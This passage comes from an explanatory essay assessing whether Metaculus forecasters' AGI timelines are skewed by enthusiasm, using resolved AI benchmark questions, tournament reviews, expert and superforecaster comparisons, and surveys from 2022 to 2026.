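Metaculus offers no comparable check. The ESPAI's organizers know whom they invited, and they asked respondents how much they had thought about the subject. On Metaculus, anyone can answer, and there is no list of people who declined. If the site had about 15,000 forecasters in early 2022, the 354 who answered the Weak question were about 2 percent of them. This is not a true response rate, because many of the rest were probably inactive or never saw the question, but those who answered could still be a heavily self-selected group.

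### Enthusiasm and the changing median

If forecasters' enthusiasm for AI always makes their dates too early by the same amount, it could explain why Metaculus dates are earlier than other groups' dates, but not why the Metaculus median fell so far by 2023. Selection could explain the fall only if forecasters became more enthusiastic over time, either because more enthusiastic people joined or because less enthusiastic people stopped revising their forecasts.

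The shift to later dates in 2025 is harder to explain this way. Between February and August, the Strong question's median moved more than two years later while 242 people joined. If the newcomers caused that, they must have expected AGI later than the people already there. This is possible, since AI had become everyday news and the question may have begun to attract people with a more ordinary interest in it. But the newcomers would then have had the opposite effect to the one Halperin suspected in 2022.

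Forecasts from named people avoid this problem, because the same people appear each time. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks a number of them in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, several of them, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, moved their dates later, as the Metaculus crowd did. Only Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier, and the Strong question's median also moved earlier in the first half of that year.

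These prominent people follow AI closely, so they may share any enthusiasm that Metaculus forecasters have. But they moved their own dates in the same directions as the Metaculus median, and a change in who was answering can't explain those revisions.

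## Did Metaculus forecasters read the evidence better?

The two AGI questions are still open, but many shorter-range AI questions have resolved, so their outcomes can be used to test the forecasters' judgment. If enthusiasm makes people's AGI dates too early, it would probably also make them overestimate progress on other AI questions, and progress should have been slower than Metaculus forecast. If Metaculus forecasters instead read the evidence well, their forecasts should have been accurate, and their AGI dates should have moved before other groups' did.

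### Metaculus's record up to 2023

In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon compared Metaculus's AI forecasts with what happened. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17.5 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, the probability of a total that low would have been about 2.5 percent. But a slow spell in AI research delays many developments at once, so the real probability was higher. At least half the questions also covered periods of less than three months. Dillon called the result weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

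By his rough coding, his 16 questions with numeric answers split evenly, with eight on the side of faster progress and eight on the side of slower progress. But the forecasters were far too confident. The true answer fell in the middle half of their distribution only twice, when it should have been about eight times. Some misses had little to do with what AI could do. For example, one score didn't improve because nobody seemed to have tried, and one team met the technical requirement but never submitted the result to a journal. Forecasts on the Weak and Strong questions could miss for similar reasons.

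Metaculus published its own review in 2023, partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with a number or date as the answer. Metaculus graded the yes-or-no forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

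The community prediction scored 0.207 on AI questions, about the same as a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said either 29 or 71 percent every time. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a community score of 0.127 across all subjects, which corresponds to saying 15 or 85 percent. Metaculus forecasters therefore knew something about the future of AI, but less than they usually know about the subjects they forecast. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most.

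The crowd did better on the other 88 questions. Its Brier score, averaged over every possible cut-off, was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat distribution. Neither result shows whether the errors leaned towards fast or slow progress, and that direction matters more for the enthusiasm explanation.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for such a lean. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament, which offered prize money, in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Prieto used a Metaculus aggregate that gave more weight to users with good records, and checked where each true value fell on the final probability curve. If the forecasts were unbiased, those positions would be spread evenly along the curve. He found no sign of bias across all 69 questions.

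The direction of the error varied by subject, however. AI systems did better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) than the crowd expected. Computing power and the number of new papers grew less than expected. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain the difference.

Enthusiasm alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because an enthusiast should overestimate the AI systems themselves. The overestimates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months can depend on conference deadlines. Prieto adds that most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, so they cover a different period from today's.

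The tournament forecasts were not especially accurate. About 70 percent beat a flat distribution, but the tournament's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions with numeric or date answers. Part of the difference may be because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved.

Prieto also scored an earlier set of 34 questions that top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered in 2019 and 2020. The safety experts must have been about as interested in AI as anyone on the site, yet he found no bias in that group's forecasts either. Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, also found decent accuracy and calibration on 22 questions, though these covered the same four subjects as the tournament and probably overlap with its questions.

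### How other groups did on the same benchmarks

An accurate crowd may still be no more accurate than other forecasters. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts that several groups made in the summer of 2022. The groups predicted the best scores as of 30 June 2023 on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the collection of exam questions that the Strong question uses.

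Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt, and both results fell well within his range. The forecasting platform Hypermind closed its forecasts a month later, after he had published his own, but the MMLU result was still far above anything its forecasters thought likely. Hypermind did better on MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, but with only two benchmarks, the ranking could be due to luck.

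Steinhardt also ranked Metaculus above the XPT's experts, and the experts above its superforecasters. This comparison was partly circular because he used Metaculus's latest forecast in place of the 2024 scores the XPT asked about, which were not yet known.

The actual results later confirmed the order of the two XPT groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

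| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are the same superforecasters whose date for advanced AI was 20 years later than Metaculus's. Their benchmark forecasts suggest that at least some of that gap came from underestimating AI. A general reluctance to expect change doesn't explain the underestimate, because they overestimated climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered weapons and energy, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

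### Enthusiasts and skeptics in 2025 and 2026

A survey by the website AI Digest shows more directly how enthusiasm affects forecasts. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and Epoch AI describes them as mainly junior AI professionals. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If self-selection by AI enthusiasts makes forecasts too aggressive, this group should have overestimated progress in 2025.

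| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
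| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents overestimated progress on one benchmark, underestimated it on two and were almost exactly right on two. They predicted about half the true revenue. An outdated starting figure explains some of that error, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a better one, their growth rates would have given at most $19.2 billion. Of the quantities in the table, they overestimated only public concern about technology by a large factor.

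The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of respondents answered afterward, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. Overall, their forecasts were about as accurate as the others', and their slight disadvantage could easily be due to chance.

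Evidence on Metaculus itself is limited, as no broad scoring of its AI questions from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. In February 2025, ten users answered its question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025). Their median forecast was 94.2 percent, and they gave a 25 percent chance to a score below 90.5 percent. The result was 80.9 percent, so they overestimated progress by more than the AI Digest respondents did, though ten people is a small sample.

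Todd scored other groups in October 2026, using 18 months of forecasts, many of them from LEAP, where he is a panelist. Experts underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public did. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, a level it reached in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate reached $100 billion by July.

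Todd expected faster progress than most panelists but still underestimated it. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The heads of AI companies were the main people who overestimated progress, and their six-month predictions took between six and 18 months to come true. In this period, the people with the most obvious reasons to be enthusiastic made smaller errors than the superforecasters.

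Even a specialist's forecast could go out of date within weeks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, its author's January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate already looked too low.

Todd's comparison has limits. He had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he gave most space to benchmarks and revenue, which both rose quickly. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The errors also come from a single period of fast progress, when anyone who always expects fast progress will look like a good forecaster. The results from Dillon's questions, which covered an earlier period, weakly suggest the opposite.

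### Did Metaculus move too late?

Forecasters can be roughly right but still respond slowly to news. In April 2022, after the Weak question's median had moved several years earlier, Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had reached years before. He mocked the forecasters again in May, when the median fell after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play Atari games. He said Gato hadn't changed his own view.

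Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasts to compare with Metaculus's. Yudkowsky had declined to name years, saying only that his behavior seemed to imply a median well before 2050. That is too vague to show that he was ahead of Metaculus, whose median was in the early 2040s before it fell in April.

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, agreed with Yudkowsky on the substance. In the comments on Jotto999's post, he argued that Gato merely combined components that researchers had already published, so the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier. He thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but accepted that he had little record to prove it and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him. He later came 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey,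 a good result, but one that covers only one year.

David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, said he had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, as the Weak question requires. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Someone who already knew that the components existed could still have learned something from Gato about what researchers would choose to build.

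Another forecaster replied to Yudkowsky that the median was so volatile that it would probably fall by five years at some point in the next three years. On the general AI question, he gave such a fall an 80 percent chance and a five-year rise an 85 percent chance. Both soon happened, as the median rose from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later fell to March 2038.

A forecast can move steadily in one direction without the forecasters being slow to update. A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of what they expect to believe tomorrow, but that allows many small moves one way and a few large ones the other. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will come up within ten days. The correct forecast starts at 65 percent and falls after each roll that isn't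 a zero, reaching 10 percent before the last roll. A zero on any day would raise it to 100 percent. In June 2022, Alexander acknowledged on Astral Codex Ten that he had been wrong to find such patterns suspicious.

The post itself tested about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus by checking whether a rise one day made another rise likely the next day. On most questions, a fall was more likely to follow, probably because small random movements reversed themselves. Forecasts on the busiest questions tended slightly to keep moving in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but this tendency vanished over two days. Alexander's answer to the question in the title was "probably no".

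This test doesn't settle Yudkowsky's complaint about years of delay on AI questions. The history of the medians is more relevant, but the evidence is mixed. The Weak question's median fell over a long period between 2020 and 2023, which is the kind of one-way movement he described. The Strong question's median changed direction several times, which would not happen if forecasters were merely slow. Overreaction or changes in who was forecasting would better explain those reversals.

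Both Metaculus medians fell a long way before the ESPAI's date for HLMI dropped in 2023. This favors the view that Metaculus forecasters read the evidence better than the researchers the ESPAI surveyed. However, the Strong question's median had risen sharply just before its fall, and newcomers may have caused much of the fall in April 2022.

Having others move towards one's view is also weaker evidence of good forecasting than being right. Suppose ten events each have a 90 percent chance, the crowd says 90 percent for each, and one person says 99 percent. If nine events happen, the crowd will have moved towards that person on those nine, but the person's Brier score of 0.098 is worse than the crowd's 0.090. The same caution applies when Metaculus moves towards Yudkowsky's view or researchers move towards that of Metaculus.

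### Why a good record doesn't settle the date of AGI

Forecasters can predict next year's benchmark score by extending the recent trend, and in the XPT this method was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster. To predict a date for AGI, forecasters must also judge how long the trend will last, which abilities the benchmarks leave out and, for the Metaculus questions, when somebody will run the required tests. Prieto found that accuracy was no worse on questions about two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead, but the first forecasts on the Weak question were for a date about 31 years away.

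The AI Digest survey shows that accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence for a forecaster's AGI date. Respondents who expected HLMI after the group's median of 2030 predicted benchmarks just as well as the others, so the results support their later dates equally. The AI Futures Project notes that it would be naive to conclude from the respondents' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts that HLMI is on track for 2030. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree on future benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. It contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away.

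LEAP has a similar mismatch. Its superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than its experts did, yet gave a slightly earlier date for AGI. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks, including AI.

Metaculus's record also comes from a partly different group of forecasters. Between 25 and 100 users answered each question in the tournament that Prieto studied, whereas more than 1,700 have answered the Strong question. Most of the people behind its median therefore had no part in a typical tournament forecast. Metaculus also warns that a good record across many AI questions doesn't guarantee that any particular AI forecast will be accurate.

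The record is still useful for parts of the AGI questions. Metaculus forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark scores, so there is little reason to think they were too optimistic about the exam and programming tests. The cases Dillon describes in which nobody tried are more relevant to the Turing test and the model car.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the next group of XPT questions, which resolves in 2030, to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the more distant future.
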